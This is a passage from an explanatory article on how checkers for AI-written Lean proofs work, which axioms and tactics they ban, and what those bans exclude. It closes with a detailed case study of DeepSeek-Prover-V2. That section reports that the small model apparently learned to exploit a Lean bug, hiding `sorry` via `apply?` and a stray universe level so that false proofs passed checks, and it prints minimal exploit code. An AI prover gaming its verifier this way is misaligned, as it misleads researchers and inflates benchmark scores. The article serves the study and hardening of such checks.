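4. **Statement comparison.** The theorem in the solution must match the one in the challenge, and so must every definition that the statement uses. A solution that redefines `+` fails here.
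5. **Permitted axioms.** Comparator collects the axioms behind each proof and rejects any that the settings do not list. If the prover had written `native_decide` in the example, the solution would fail at this step.
6. **Kernels.** Lean's kernel checks the whole solution again, and the judge can ask for other kernels as well.

Comparator has no list of forbidden tactics, but in practice it disallows `native_decide`, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues say, because that tactic depends on an axiom outside the usual list of three permitted axioms.

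The first versions offered only nanoda as an extra kernel for the last step. Lean now ships with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, the partially verified lean4lean, and the verified con-leche and con-ron. The option `--paranoid` runs several independently written kernels, so a false proof has to get past all of them. According to The Lean Language Reference, users must still trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the security of the sandbox and comparator's own code. They must also trust the challenge file, where a human may have written the wrong statement. In December 2025 Jason Rute argued that challenge files are worth having even without comparator, because they publicly specify what a proof is supposed to establish.

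When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, Comparator's documentation requires an additional check of the answer, possibly by a human. Suppose the challenge is to supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Every statement matches and the proof uses no forbidden axiom, but the original question remains unanswered.

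### Benchmarks and provers

The benchmark lean-eval, from Lean's developers, uses comparator alone to decide whether a problem is solved, and always requires approval from both Lean's kernel and nanoda. According to its *Submit* page, the benchmark copies only the solver's proof files into a fresh workspace and ignores everything else, including any edited challenge or build file, so that solvers can't change the rules. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, uses the same workspaces. Its AI agents can read the settings, but only their proof files count.

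PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used SafeVerify to check some of its submissions, so those proofs had to do without `native_decide`.

CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had a looser rule when it appeared. *CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) required that a solution contain no `sorry`, define no new axioms, compile without errors and leave the statement unchanged. It did not mention `native_decide`, which two of the three Gemini solutions in its appendix use. One counts the ways to choose three numbers from 1 to 20 with no two consecutive, and compiled code confirms that the answer is 816. The other splits a claim about arithmetic modulo 21 into 20 cases and uses `native_decide` on each.

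Both proofs would fail under comparator's usual settings. The wording of CombiBench's rule has also become ambiguous since `native_decide` was redesigned, because the old version used only axioms built into Lean and the current one defines an axiom for each computation. A checker that searches the text for the word `axiom` would still accept the two proofs, but one that inspects the compiled file would reject them.

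Differences like this make scores hard to compare. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) solves 10 of the 23 problems in FormalQualBench, a benchmark of well-known theorems such as the Banach–Stone theorem. Readers can compare that count with another prover's only if they know that both faced the same rule. These differences probably matter most in combinatorics and number theory, where a long finite calculation can settle a problem.

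Papers about provers vary just as much. Two systems that each proved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad show the range. *Aristotle* (2025), from the company Harmonic, counts a problem as solved only if the Lean proof has no gaps or "unsound axioms like sorryAx". (It handles geometry separately.) When its search finds a proof, the system writes it to a self-contained file and runs that through Lean again to check for kernel errors and see which axioms it uses. The paper doesn't list the permitted axioms. Aristotle learns from proofs that its search finds, so the same check probably applies during training.

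*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, doesn't list permitted axioms or give a rule on `native_decide`. The reward is 1 if the system proves the formal statement and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for a badly formatted answer. `verify_proof` checks the final proof through Lean, and the paper mentions a safeguard against false positives from tactics such as `apply?`. Its two sample proofs end with `#print axioms`, which suggests the researchers looked at the output, but the paper doesn't explain which axioms they accepted.

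The more recent *ProofEvolve* (2026) is more explicit. It permits only the three standard axioms and rejects `native_decide` by name. It applied this rule to the published proofs of an earlier system, Goedel-Prover, and kept 20,554 statement-proof pairs. Outsiders can likewise impose a stricter rule on other provers' published proofs. SafeVerify has separate versions for the solutions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover, each matched to the Lean release that the prover used.

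The ban on `sorry` usually applies only to the final answer. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) tells its model to use `sorry` freely while planning, so Lean can check the outline of an argument before the details are filled in. When the model submits the main theorem, the system keeps only the proof body and attaches it to the original statement. It discards every other top-level declaration, which removes any added axiom or changed definition. This step alone cannot block `native_decide`, which can be used inside a proof body.

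| Who sets the rule | What it forbids | How it is enforced | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | `native_decide`; axioms off its list | Linter; daily check with nanoda | Publication |
| `leanchecker` (formerly lean4checker) | Declarations the kernel rejects; no axiom list | Replay through Lean's kernel | Any compiled project |
| SafeVerify | Non-standard axioms; changed statements | Replay, comparison and axiom audit | Evaluation |
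| comparator | Axioms the judge has not permitted; changed statements | Sandbox, comparison, axiom audit and one or more kernels | Evaluation; checking untrusted proofs |
| Lean Eval, *AutoformBench* | As in comparator | Comparator on a fresh workspace | Evaluation |
| PutnamBench leaderboard | As in SafeVerify | SafeVerify, for some submissions | Evaluation |
| Liu and colleagues (CombiBench) | `sorry`, new axioms, changed statements; no stated ban on `native_decide` | Conditions on the code without comments; compilation | Evaluation |
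| Hatfield | 19 tokens; any warning | Text search, build and axiom audit | Evaluation |
| *AXLE* | `sorry`; non-standard axioms, unless the user exempts them | Axiom audit without replay | Any use of the service |
| *ProofEvolve* | Placeholders, `native_decide`, non-standard axioms | Kernel check and axiom audit | Evaluation; choice of data |
| *Goedel-Architect* | `sorry` in the final proof; changed statements | Prompt; rebuild under the original statement | Evaluation |
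| *Aristotle* | Gaps and "unsound axioms"; no published list | Second run of the finished file | Evaluation; probably training |
| *Seed-Prover* | No stated rule on axioms or `native_decide` | Verification through Lean | Training and evaluation |
| *PhysProver* | `sorry`, `admit`, `apply?` | Token ban | Training |

Most of these rules govern evaluation, and a prover can train under one rule and be tested under another. If training rewards proofs that use `native_decide` and the benchmark rejects them, the prover may learn to rely on proofs that earn no credit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers build the strictest available verification into the training reward. They also want benchmark authors to specify which tactics they allow and to keep the exact proof, so that others can recheck it under a different rule.

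## Which valid proofs the bans exclude in principle

When a strict checker rejects a valid proof, the theorem may still have another proof that the checker accepts. To determine which theorems a ban rules out, one has to separate three claims about a statement: that it is true, that it follows from Lean's standard axioms, and that the kernel can check some proof of it within the time and memory allowed.

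### True, provable and checkable

A positive integer is powerful if each of its prime factors divides it at least twice. For example, 8 and 9 are powerful, but 10 is not. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1976 that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful, and the conjecture was still open in July 2026, according to *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*.

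A computer search that nobody has formally verified implies that no such triple exists below $10^{22}$. If the search was right, this claim is true and follows from the standard axioms, since a long enough proof could go through the numbers one by one. But nobody has written a proof of it that Lean's kernel could check in practice. The paper's theorem, which uses only the kernel and the standard axioms, stops at $10^{14}$, and its checks took about 30 hours of processor time.

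So "checkable" depends on a budget. With a time limit $T$ and a memory limit $M$, a checker can accept a statement $S$ only if

$$\exists\, \pi : \quad \pi \text{ proves } S, \quad \mathrm{time}(\pi) \le T, \quad \mathrm{memory}(\pi) \le M,$$

where the proof $\pi$ uses only permitted axioms. A ban on `native_decide` removes many of the cheapest proofs from this search. The theorem survives if a permitted proof still fits the budget.

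A statement can also be true but unprovable from Lean's standard axioms. If those axioms are consistent, `False` cannot be derived from them, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove this from those axioms alone.

### Unfinished proofs

The ban on `sorry` excludes no finished proof. An author who has the missing piece can write it in. The nearest thing to a loss is a complete argument with a leftover gap that it never uses:

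```lean
theorem leftover_gap : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  have unused : 3 + 3 = 6 := by sorry
  decide
```

Here `decide` proves the theorem without using `unused`. An audit still lists `sorryAx`, because the proof term contains the unused claim. Deleting the middle line removes `sorryAx` from the audit.

A nearly complete proof is a different matter. Suppose a prover splits a hard theorem into 20 claims, proves 19 of them and writes `sorry` for the last. Under a reward of 1 or 0, it earns as much as a prover that wrote nothing. The 19 proofs are valid, though, and together they establish a real theorem, which Lean would accept in this form:

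```lean
theorem main_of_gap (gap : LastClaim) : MainTheorem := ...
```

This shows that the main theorem holds if the last claim does. That may be useful to a mathematician, but it isn't the theorem the benchmark requires.

The all-or-nothing reward causes this loss, and a training system could in principle reward partial progress without accepting `sorry` as a proof. In *Visored*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a prover that reads mathematics in a restricted form of English, and they suggest rewarding each step of a proof separately. They have not yet trained a model this way. But a prover could earn partial credit by proving 19 trivial claims and leaving the whole difficulty in the twentieth, which might simply restate the theorem.

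### Axioms and hypotheses

People add axioms for better reasons than cheating. Some statements are independent of the standard axioms, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. In Mathlib one can write it as

```lean
Cardinal.continuum = Cardinal.aleph 1
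```

If the standard axioms are consistent, no prover can prove this statement or its negation from them. Only an extra axiom could settle it. Lean's manual mentions this use of axioms, to add principles that Lean's logic lacks.

A mathematician who only wants to know what follows from an assumption doesn't need an axiom, however. For any assumption $A$ and conclusion $B$,

$$\text{standard axioms} + A \vdash B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{standard axioms} \vdash A \to B.$$

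The symbol $\vdash$ means "prove". In Lean, the author deletes the axiom and adds a hypothesis with the same content to the theorem. The proof can stay almost unchanged, because an axiom has no definition for the kernel to unfold, and a hypothesis serves just as well. (If the proof uses a general axiom at several of Lean's type levels, it may need a separate hypothesis for each.)

*Coprime pairs with equal sum of divisors, assuming smooth shifted primes* (2026) takes this approach. It concerns pairs such as 14 and 15, which have no common factor and whose divisors both add up to 24. The argument needs a large supply of primes $p$ for which $p + 1$ has only small prime factors. The paper assumes that enough of them exist. Its formal theorem receives the assumption as `H`:

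```lean
theorem erdos824_of_smoothSuccessorWeak
    (H : SmoothSuccessorHypWeak) :
    ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∃ X₀ : ℝ, ∀ X : ℕ, X₀ ≤ X →
      (X : ℝ) ^ (2 - ε) < (h X : ℝ)
```

`h X` counts the pairs below `X`. The conclusion is that for any positive $\varepsilon$, this count exceeds $X^{2-\varepsilon}$ once $X$ is large enough. If the paper had declared `H` as an axiom, a strict checker would reject the result. As a hypothesis, `H` adds no axioms to the audit, and readers can see from the statement that the result depends on it.

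Adding a hypothesis to the theorem doesn't work when a benchmark fixes the statement. Comparator, for example, rejects the modified theorem because it no longer matches the challenge.

A benchmark sometimes has to exclude proofs that assume a published theorem. One lean-eval problem, which Morrison submitted in *Chen theorem for Markoff graphs*, is itself a published theorem. It concerns a graph built from the nonzero solutions of an equation modulo a prime $p$ greater than 3, and it states that $p$ divides the size of every connected component. A solver who could assume this theorem, as an axiom or as a hypothesis, would have nothing left to prove.

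The ban does more harm when the published theorem is only one step in the solution. Suppose another problem followed from Chen's theorem in five lines. A journal referee would accept a citation, but a prover would first have to formalise Chen's entire proof, perhaps thousands of lines, unless Mathlib already contained it. The solution exists in principle and uses only the standard axioms, but under a strict rule a prover that cannot formalise Chen's proof receives no reward for the five lines it could write.

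A benchmark author can avoid this by adding the published theorem to the problem as a hypothesis that every solver may use. The author could instead permit it as an axiom in comparator's settings, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise against this.

### Finite computations in the kernel

`native_decide` and `decide` start from the same decision procedure. If the compiled procedure returns `true`, and the compiler and its replacement functions are correct, the procedure's definition should normally give `true` in Lean's logic too. The kernel can then reach the same answer by unfolding the definition. This takes many more steps but no new mathematical idea, and the resulting proof adds no axiom.

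Some practical evidence supports this. GasStationManager had an AI coding agent replace the uses of `native_decide` in Aristotle's solutions from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and in a few proofs by Kimina-Prover. Every attempt eventually succeeded, although most of the replaced uses were small calculations.

An exception involves functions marked `partial`, which the programmer hasn't proved to terminate. The function below repeatedly halves $n$ if it is even or replaces it with $3n + 1$ if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1.

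```lean
partial def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0
  else if n % 2 = 0 then 1 + steps (n / 2)
  else 1 + steps (3 * n + 1)

theorem steps_six : steps 6 = 8 := by native_decide
```

Starting from 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the answer is right. But Lean's logic treats `steps` as an opaque constant that takes a number and returns a number, and the kernel has no access to its definition. `steps_six` therefore cannot be proved from the standard axioms, and a ban on native evaluation excludes the theorem itself.

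It is easy to state a version that the kernel can prove. The usual trick is to add a counter, known as fuel, that falls by one at each step:

```lean
def stepsFuel : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, _ => 0
  | fuel + 1, n =>
    if n ≤ 1 then 0
    else if n % 2 = 0 then 1 + stepsFuel fuel (n / 2)
    else 1 + stepsFuel fuel (3 * n + 1)

theorem stepsFuel_six : stepsFuel 20 6 = 8 := by decide +kernel
```

The counter guarantees that the function stops, so Lean accepts its definition in the logic and the kernel can unfold it.

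Fuel also helps with a more common problem. Many library functions use well-founded recursion, in which a proof that some quantity shrinks at each step shows that the function terminates. To unfold such a function, the kernel may also have to unfold the termination proof, and it can get stuck there. The Lean Language Reference warns that `decide` may fail for this reason. The kernel can also get stuck if the decision procedure was built with rewriting tactics such as `rw` and `simp`, or reaches an axiom such as `Classical.choice`.

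When `decide` gets stuck, the statement may still have a kernel proof. The powerful-number project could not use Mathlib's integer square root inside `decide`, so it wrote its own version using binary search, which halves the range of possible answers at each step. With 64 units of fuel, the function works for every number below $2^{64}$. The project then proved once that the result $r$ satisfies $r^2 \le n < (r+1)^2$, so later proofs can rely on it.

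Even when nothing gets stuck, the kernel may be too slow. Carneiro said in the thread by Voss that the kernel's algorithm is "not really optimized at all". It does use a fast arithmetic library for Lean's built-in natural numbers. But with a user-defined copy of them, it would have to calculate in unary, where 1,000 is zero with the successor function applied a thousand times. Two definitions that mean the same thing to a mathematician can therefore take the kernel very different amounts of time to compute with.

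Memory is often the harder limit, because the kernel keeps the whole calculation in memory. In the powerful-number project, a single `decide` completed the search up to $10^8$ in 12.6 seconds. At $10^9$ it used more than 1.7 GB of memory and never finished.

The project used two lemmas and careful engineering to get from there to $10^{14}$. The first lemma is that a triple must start with an odd number, because one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 2 but not by 4, and so is not powerful. The first and last numbers are then odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. By the second lemma, every odd powerful number has the form $a^2 b^3$, so the kernel can generate these numbers directly instead of testing every integer.

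The project divided the range into 3,204 intervals and checked each in a separate process, which released its memory when it finished. Only seven pairs remained. The smallest is 25 and 27, and the number between them, 26, isn't powerful because it is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The project also had the kernel compute a table of possible values of $b$ once instead of for each interval. In a test on the smaller range up to $10^{12}$, this made the checks 23.8 times as fast.

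This work produced a proof without native axioms, but a typical training run would still reject it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* sets a 15-second limit, which the search up to $10^8$ would just meet on comparable hardware. In the proof for $10^{14}$, the slowest interval alone takes 61 seconds. The proof's logic is no weaker, but a prover that learns only from the reward would get the same signal as for a failed proof.

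### Proofs from SAT solvers

The ban on native evaluation also excludes proofs by `bv_decide`, the tactic for strings of bits. This example states a fact about 64-bit numbers:

```lean
import Std.Tactic.BVDecide

theorem add_and_or (x y : BitVec 64) :
    (x &&& y) + (x ||| y) = x + y := by
  bv_decide
```

`&&&` gives a 1 in each position where both numbers have a 1, and `|||` gives a 1 where at least one of them does. Testing every pair of inputs would take $2^{128}$ calculations, far too many even for compiled code, so `bv_decide` translates the assumption that the two sides differ into a logical formula about individual bits. The SAT solver finds no values that make the formula true, and its certificate lists the steps that lead to a contradiction.

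Lean's check of the certificate is an example of proof by reflection, in which one proves a general theorem about a checking function once and afterwards only has to run the function. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* gives the theorem for `bv_decide`:

$$\texttt{verifyCert}(F, c) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; F \text{ has no solution},$$

where $F$ is the formula and $c$ the certificate. A strict audit objects only to the last step, in which compiled code evaluates `verifyCert` on the particular certificate.

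The example has a short proof by ordinary reasoning. In every bit position, `x &&& y` and `x ||| y` together have as many 1s as `x` and `y`, so the sums are equal. But a formula that describes a real circuit may have no such pattern, or none that anyone has noticed, and the certificate may then be the only known proof.

Certificates can be checked without compiled code. *PBLean* (2026) does this for a related kind of problem, in which the constraints are inequalities between weighted sums of variables that can be 0 or 1. It proves 15 lemmas, each about one operation the solver may perform. The simplest, for addition, is that if a set of values satisfies two inequalities, it also satisfies their sum.

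$$\sum_i a_i x_i \ge A \;\text{ and }\; \sum_i b_i x_i \ge B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_i (a_i + b_i)\, x_i \ge A + B$$

*PBLean* can build an explicit proof term from a certificate, applying the right lemma at each step, and the kernel checks the whole term. This method needs no native axiom. *PBLean* also has a reflective checker, but it runs through `native_decide`, so it would fail a strict audit.

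An explicit proof grows with the certificate, and Böving pointed out in GasStationManager's thread that certificates can reach hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. He said that translating one into an ordinary Lean proof would be trivial, but that the kernel would have trouble processing the result. A record of every step of the compiled checker would be just as unwieldy. The difficulty with these theorems is checking the proof, so a better prover helps only if it finds a much shorter argument.

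A ban on native checks can also exclude larger proofs that depend on a certificate. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates* uses facts established by a SAT solver in larger proofs about circuits. A strict audit rejects the final theorem if any step relies on a native check, even if the kernel has checked everything else.

### Eleven numbers with three divisors

The miniF2F problem `mathd_numbertheory_221` is small enough to compare these routes in full. The task is to prove that exactly 11 positive integers below 1000 have exactly three divisors.

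```lean
theorem mathd_numbertheory_221 (S : Finset ℕ)
    (h₀ : ∀ x : ℕ, x ∈ S ↔
      0 < x ∧ x < 1000 ∧ x.divisors.card = 3) :
    S.card = 11 := by
  have listed : S = Finset.filter
      (fun n => 0 < n ∧ n.divisors.card = 3)
      (Finset.range 1000) := by
    ext n
    rw [h₀, Finset.mem_filter, Finset.mem_range]
    tauto
  rw [listed]
  native_decide
```

At first, neither `decide` nor `native_decide` can prove the goal, because `S` is a variable and the hypothesis `h₀` describes its members without listing them, so there is nothing to compute. The lines under `have listed` prove that `S` equals an explicit set, built by taking the numbers from 0 to 999 and keeping those that pass a test. After `rw [listed]`, the goal is a concrete calculation. Zhai and colleagues give a handwritten proof that follows the same plan and also ends in `native_decide`.

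The cost of the calculation depends on how Mathlib finds divisors. *Divisor Finsets*, a page of library documentation, gives the definition: take every number from 1 to $n$ and keep those that divide $n$. This requires $n$ divisibility tests for each $n$, and in total

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 999 = \frac{999 \times 1000}{2} = 499{,}500.$$

Half a million divisions are trivial for compiled code but a substantial calculation for the kernel, which must also unfold definitions of sets, filters and divisibility for every test.

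A little number theory avoids nearly all of this work. If $n = p_1^{e_1} \cdots p_k^{e_k}$ is the factorisation of $n$ into distinct primes, the number of divisors is

$$(e_1 + 1)(e_2 + 1) \cdots (e_k + 1).$$

Since 3 is prime, this product can equal 3 only if there is a single prime, with exponent 2, so the numbers are the squares of primes. As $31^2 = 961$ and $32^2 = 1024$, only primes up to 31 matter, and there are 11 of them: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31. The kernel can easily check a general argument and a short list, but the prover has to find that argument and express it in Lean, which is harder than writing `native_decide`.

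| How the proof ends | What happens | Result under a strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| `decide` | The elaborator starts on the 499,500 tests and probably hits a default limit | No finished proof |
| `decide +kernel` | The kernel carries out the tests | Passes if time and memory suffice |
| `native_decide` | Compiled code carries out the tests | Fails because of the native axiom |
| Squares of primes | The kernel checks the general argument and the 11 primes | Passes |

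DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proof looks like the last row but seems to depend on brute force. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) includes two chatbots' reviews of the proof, which show its main steps. The proof first establishes that there are 11 primes from 2 to 31, that their squares are below 1000 and that each square has exactly three divisors. It then claims that `S` has as many members as the list of primes.

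Both chatbots, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, wrongly called the proof invalid. Claude objected that it never matches the members of `S` with the primes, or shows that no other number has three divisors. A textbook proof would need those steps, but Lean doesn't if it can calculate the size of `S` directly and find that both counts are 11. The proof apparently does this with `rfl`, a tactic that checks whether two expressions are equal by evaluating them.

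In the discussion of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, RexWang reported that the proof took minutes to check and used about 17.8 GB of memory. If the divisibility tests account for most of that memory, each used roughly 36 kilobytes. The check did not finish on another participant's laptop, which had 16 GB. GasStationManager's first attempt to run the proof through SafeVerify also failed, probably for lack of memory. The proof passed on a larger machine, and the audit showed that it used only the three standard axioms.

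The Lean version also mattered. These checks used Lean 4.9, but RexWang found that the problem generally ran fast and used little memory when Lean 4.19.0 processed the proof one tactic at a time. A valid proof that contains nothing forbidden can therefore earn full marks on one computer and zero on another.

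## Provers that passed the check without proving the theorem

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its paper reported that the larger model solved 49 PutnamBench problems, a big improvement on earlier provers. But two of the smaller model's proofs in the appendix, and one of the published miniF2F proofs, did not prove their theorems. DeepSeek's checking software had counted all three as successes because Lean never reported the `sorry` inside them.

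### How the gap stayed hidden

All three proofs use `apply?`, the command that searches the library for a usable result. If no result finishes the proof, `apply?` prints suggestions and fills the gap with a `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, normally warns when this happens. In the faulty proofs, a separate mistake involving type levels suppressed the warning.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause, and Kim Morrison reduced it to a file like this one:

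```lean
theorem anything_goes : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := anything_goes
-- error: unknown identifier 'anything_goes'
```

`Type _` refers to the types at some level and leaves Lean to work out which. Nothing in this proof settles the question, so the level becomes a parameter that appears in the proof but not in the theorem's statement. Lean treats that as an error. In version 4.9.0 the error then vanished in four steps:

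1. `apply?` created a "synthetic" `sorry`, the kind Lean normally inserts after reporting an error. But `apply?` had reported nothing.
2. The elaborator noticed the stray level and raised an error whose text included the synthetic `sorry`.
3. Lean dropped this message, because a message with a synthetic `sorry` in it is normally just a consequence of an error the user has already seen.
4. The error still stopped the elaborator before the step that adds the theorem to Lean's records and warns about `sorry`.

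The user saw no errors or warnings, but the last lines of the example show that the theorem didn't exist. Morrison called this a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because no other proof could use the supposed theorem. But a training run usually has no later proof that would expose the problem. If the pipeline rewards any file for which Lean reports neither an error nor a `sorry`, this file gets the full reward.

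The stray level in the PutnamBench proofs came from `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that converts a cardinal (the size of a set) to a natural number. Cardinals exist at every type level, so mentioning one can leave a level undetermined. The example below adapts a test case that RexWang posted in the *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* discussion.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem any_le_any (k n : ℕ) : k ≤ n := by
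  calc
    k ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
    _ = n := by simp
```

The theorem is false because it would imply 5 ≤ 3. The proof converts `n` to a cardinal and back, which achieves nothing mathematically. `simp` correctly proves that this returns `n`, and `apply?` takes the place of a proof for the impossible step.

The miniF2F problem asks for a proof that $n$ nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least $n$. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The prover's code states that inequality with `apply?` in place of a proof, then uses it as if it were proved. The stray universe level came from `Type*`, which is similar to `Type _`.

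### How Lean users found it

Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the small model, reported a problem on 1 May 2025, the day after the discussion began. Both appendix proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove only trivial facts. Jason Rute noticed that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions, a bad sign in a competition problem. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server, another team's checking software, which classified it as valid only if `sorry` was allowed.

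Auguste Poiroux then checked all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs and at first found nothing wrong. The check used Lean 4.9.0 and relied on Lean's messages, so it could miss the same errors as DeepSeek's own check. Pietro Monticone found the faulty file soon afterwards, and a plain text search by Deming Xu confirmed that no other published miniF2F proof contained `apply?`. A token ban on `apply?`, like the one in *PhysProver*, would have caught all three proofs.

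Finding the cause took another day. `apply?` had printed about 800 lines of suggestions for the miniF2F problem, and Lean's usual editor underlines only the first 500 messages, so several people suspected that the warning was there but hidden. Others blamed the REPL, the program DeepSeek's software used to send code to Lean and read the output. Zhu eventually reproduced the problem in a new project without the REPL.

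Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, said that its checker relied on warning messages and that the new prover's checker probably did too. That design fails whenever Lean omits a warning. An axiom audit examines the finished theorem instead, and would at least have shown that no finished theorem existed.

### Missing theorem or hidden sorry

Some people who examined these proofs found that Lean had stored no theorem, while others found a theorem that depended on `sorryAx`. Both findings were correct, but for different versions of Lean. Up to version 4.12.0, Lean did not store the theorem. Version 4.13.0 moved the test for stray levels to a later stage, so Lean added the theorem with its `sorry` and printed the usual warning.

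Morrison and Rob Lewis demonstrated this with Lewis's autograder, which marks students' Lean homework. On version 4.9.0 it reported that the submission did not contain the declaration, and on 4.15.0 it reported that the proof contained `sorry`. Comparator should reject the proof in either case, because it requires the theorem to be present and to use only permitted axioms.

On version 4.9.0, the common checks gave these results:

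| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's editor | Missed | No error and no `sorry` warning |
| Command-line build | Missed | The build reported success |
| lean4checker | Missed | No stored theorem to replay |
| `#print axioms` | Caught | "Unknown constant" |
| SafeVerify | Caught | Theorem not found in the submission |
| Lewis's autograder | Caught | Declaration not found |

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, called lean4checker the gold standard in general but noted that it would not have caught this error on its own. A rule against all warnings would have rejected the miniF2F proof by luck, because Lean warned about tactics in it that never ran. The rule would have accepted one of the PutnamBench proofs, which produced no warnings.

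During the investigation, Zhu found another bug that added to the confusion. In Lean 4.19.0, a theorem with an ordinary `sorry` and a stray level produces an error, but `#print axioms` reports that the theorem depends on no axioms. Xu found that version 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx` for the same file. Rute at first thought the prover had passed the axiom audit too, but it can't have exploited this bug because DeepSeek ran version 4.9.0.

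With the Lean 4.9.0 bug, only the audit catches the invalid proof, and with the 4.19.0 bug, only the build does. Zhu therefore recommended running both checks, but considered even this an ad hoc solution that a future prover might get around.

### Repairs and their limits

Zhu also found a variant that still worked in the newest Lean at the time. It put `apply?` inside the declared type of a `partial` definition, and Lean printed neither of the two messages it should have. Within days, Morrison reported a fix due in version 4.20.0-rc3.

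A more basic change would be to stop `apply?` from closing goals it cannot prove. Zhu thought this would help human users as well as AI models. Patrick Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, but was open to an optional setting. Leni Aniva suggested a setting that forbids new axioms and `sorry` for the rest of a file. Mario Carneiro pointed out that this works only until the prover learns to switch it off. Any such restriction has to be set outside the text that the prover controls.

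DeepSeek could have avoided the original bug by using a newer version of Lean. But Mathlib changes quickly, and old proofs often fail on new versions for reasons unrelated to the bug. When RexWang moved DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs to Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed theorems they used. Proofs from a prover trained on the old names would fail for the same reason, so a team that updates Lean may also have to update its data and software.

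Newer versions of Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The proof fits in a screenshot, whereas the full formalisation that Anthropic had announced runs to 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers patched it in 4.34.0-rc1. A security firm found this bug, but a prover that came across it by chance during training could have received the same check marks.

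### What happened to the scores

The three faulty proofs prompted much broader doubts. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who wrote that the Lean discussion suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" and relied on a hidden `sorry`. His worry was reasonable while DeepSeek had published only two PutnamBench proofs, both faulty, but it turned out to be wrong about the large model's results.

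George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, obtained the proofs for all 49 problems and ran them through SafeVerify, and every one passed. He also found that mistakes in the benchmark had made two of the formal statements much easier than the original problems. After DeepSeek received corrected statements, its count fell from 49 to 47 out of 657, so the drop was unrelated to `apply?`. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a later prover, uses the corrected count for comparison.

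On miniF2F, this affected one problem, in the validation half. Without it, the validation score falls from 222 to 221 out of 244 (91.0% to 90.6%). The headline result, 88.9% on the test half, did not change. DeepSeek later removed the faulty file from its published archive, and *ProofGate*, an audit of several provers' released proofs, found that all 438 remaining proofs pass a strict check.

The small model's results look worse. DeepSeek's paper originally credited it with solving 13 PutnamBench problems that the large model could not, for a combined total of 62. The 49 problems that Tsoukalas checked did not include these 13.

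### A skill or an exploit

The original paper presented those 13 problems as an unexpected success, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". It noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related lemma, `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, when it wrote proofs without reasoning in words first. The large model's proofs did not show this pattern. The paper suggested that the technique helped the small model with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

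Zhu first thought that a stray level and `apply?` appeared in the same proofs by coincidence, but later retracted this. The small model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", and the function supplied exactly what the bug required. Zhu concluded that the paper had indeed described a skill, that of exploiting a bug in the proving environment.

DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to GasStationManager in the *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* discussion, the new version says that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and that the large model's output does not show this behaviour. The earlier version gave a nearly opposite account of the behaviour.

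The large model may not have written the faulty miniF2F proof. GasStationManager suspected that it had, because its score on the relevant group of validation problems drops from 18 out of 18 to 17 in the revised paper. But according to the original paper, DeepSeek collected 220 of the 222 validation proofs during training. The other two solved problems from a different group, so the faulty proof was apparently one of the 220. A small prover with 7 billion parameters worked on those problems together with DeepSeek's general-purpose model, and the small prover may have written the proof.

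If so, the bug affected training as well as evaluation. One of DeepSeek's methods was expert iteration, in which the model attempts many problems and then trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, including any false ones. GRPO also strongly reinforces a single accidental success on a hard problem.

There is some evidence that training reinforced this behavior. Xin had seen no `apply?` in proofs by the previous prover, whose checker relied on the same kind of warnings. But the new prover also differed in its models and data, and nobody has published how often `apply?` appeared at each stage of training. Rute wondered why the prover didn't use the trick everywhere if it could prove anything. Aniva suspected that training hadn't lasted long enough for one behavior to dominate. The trick also requires the stray level, without which `apply?` usually triggers the warning and gets no reward.

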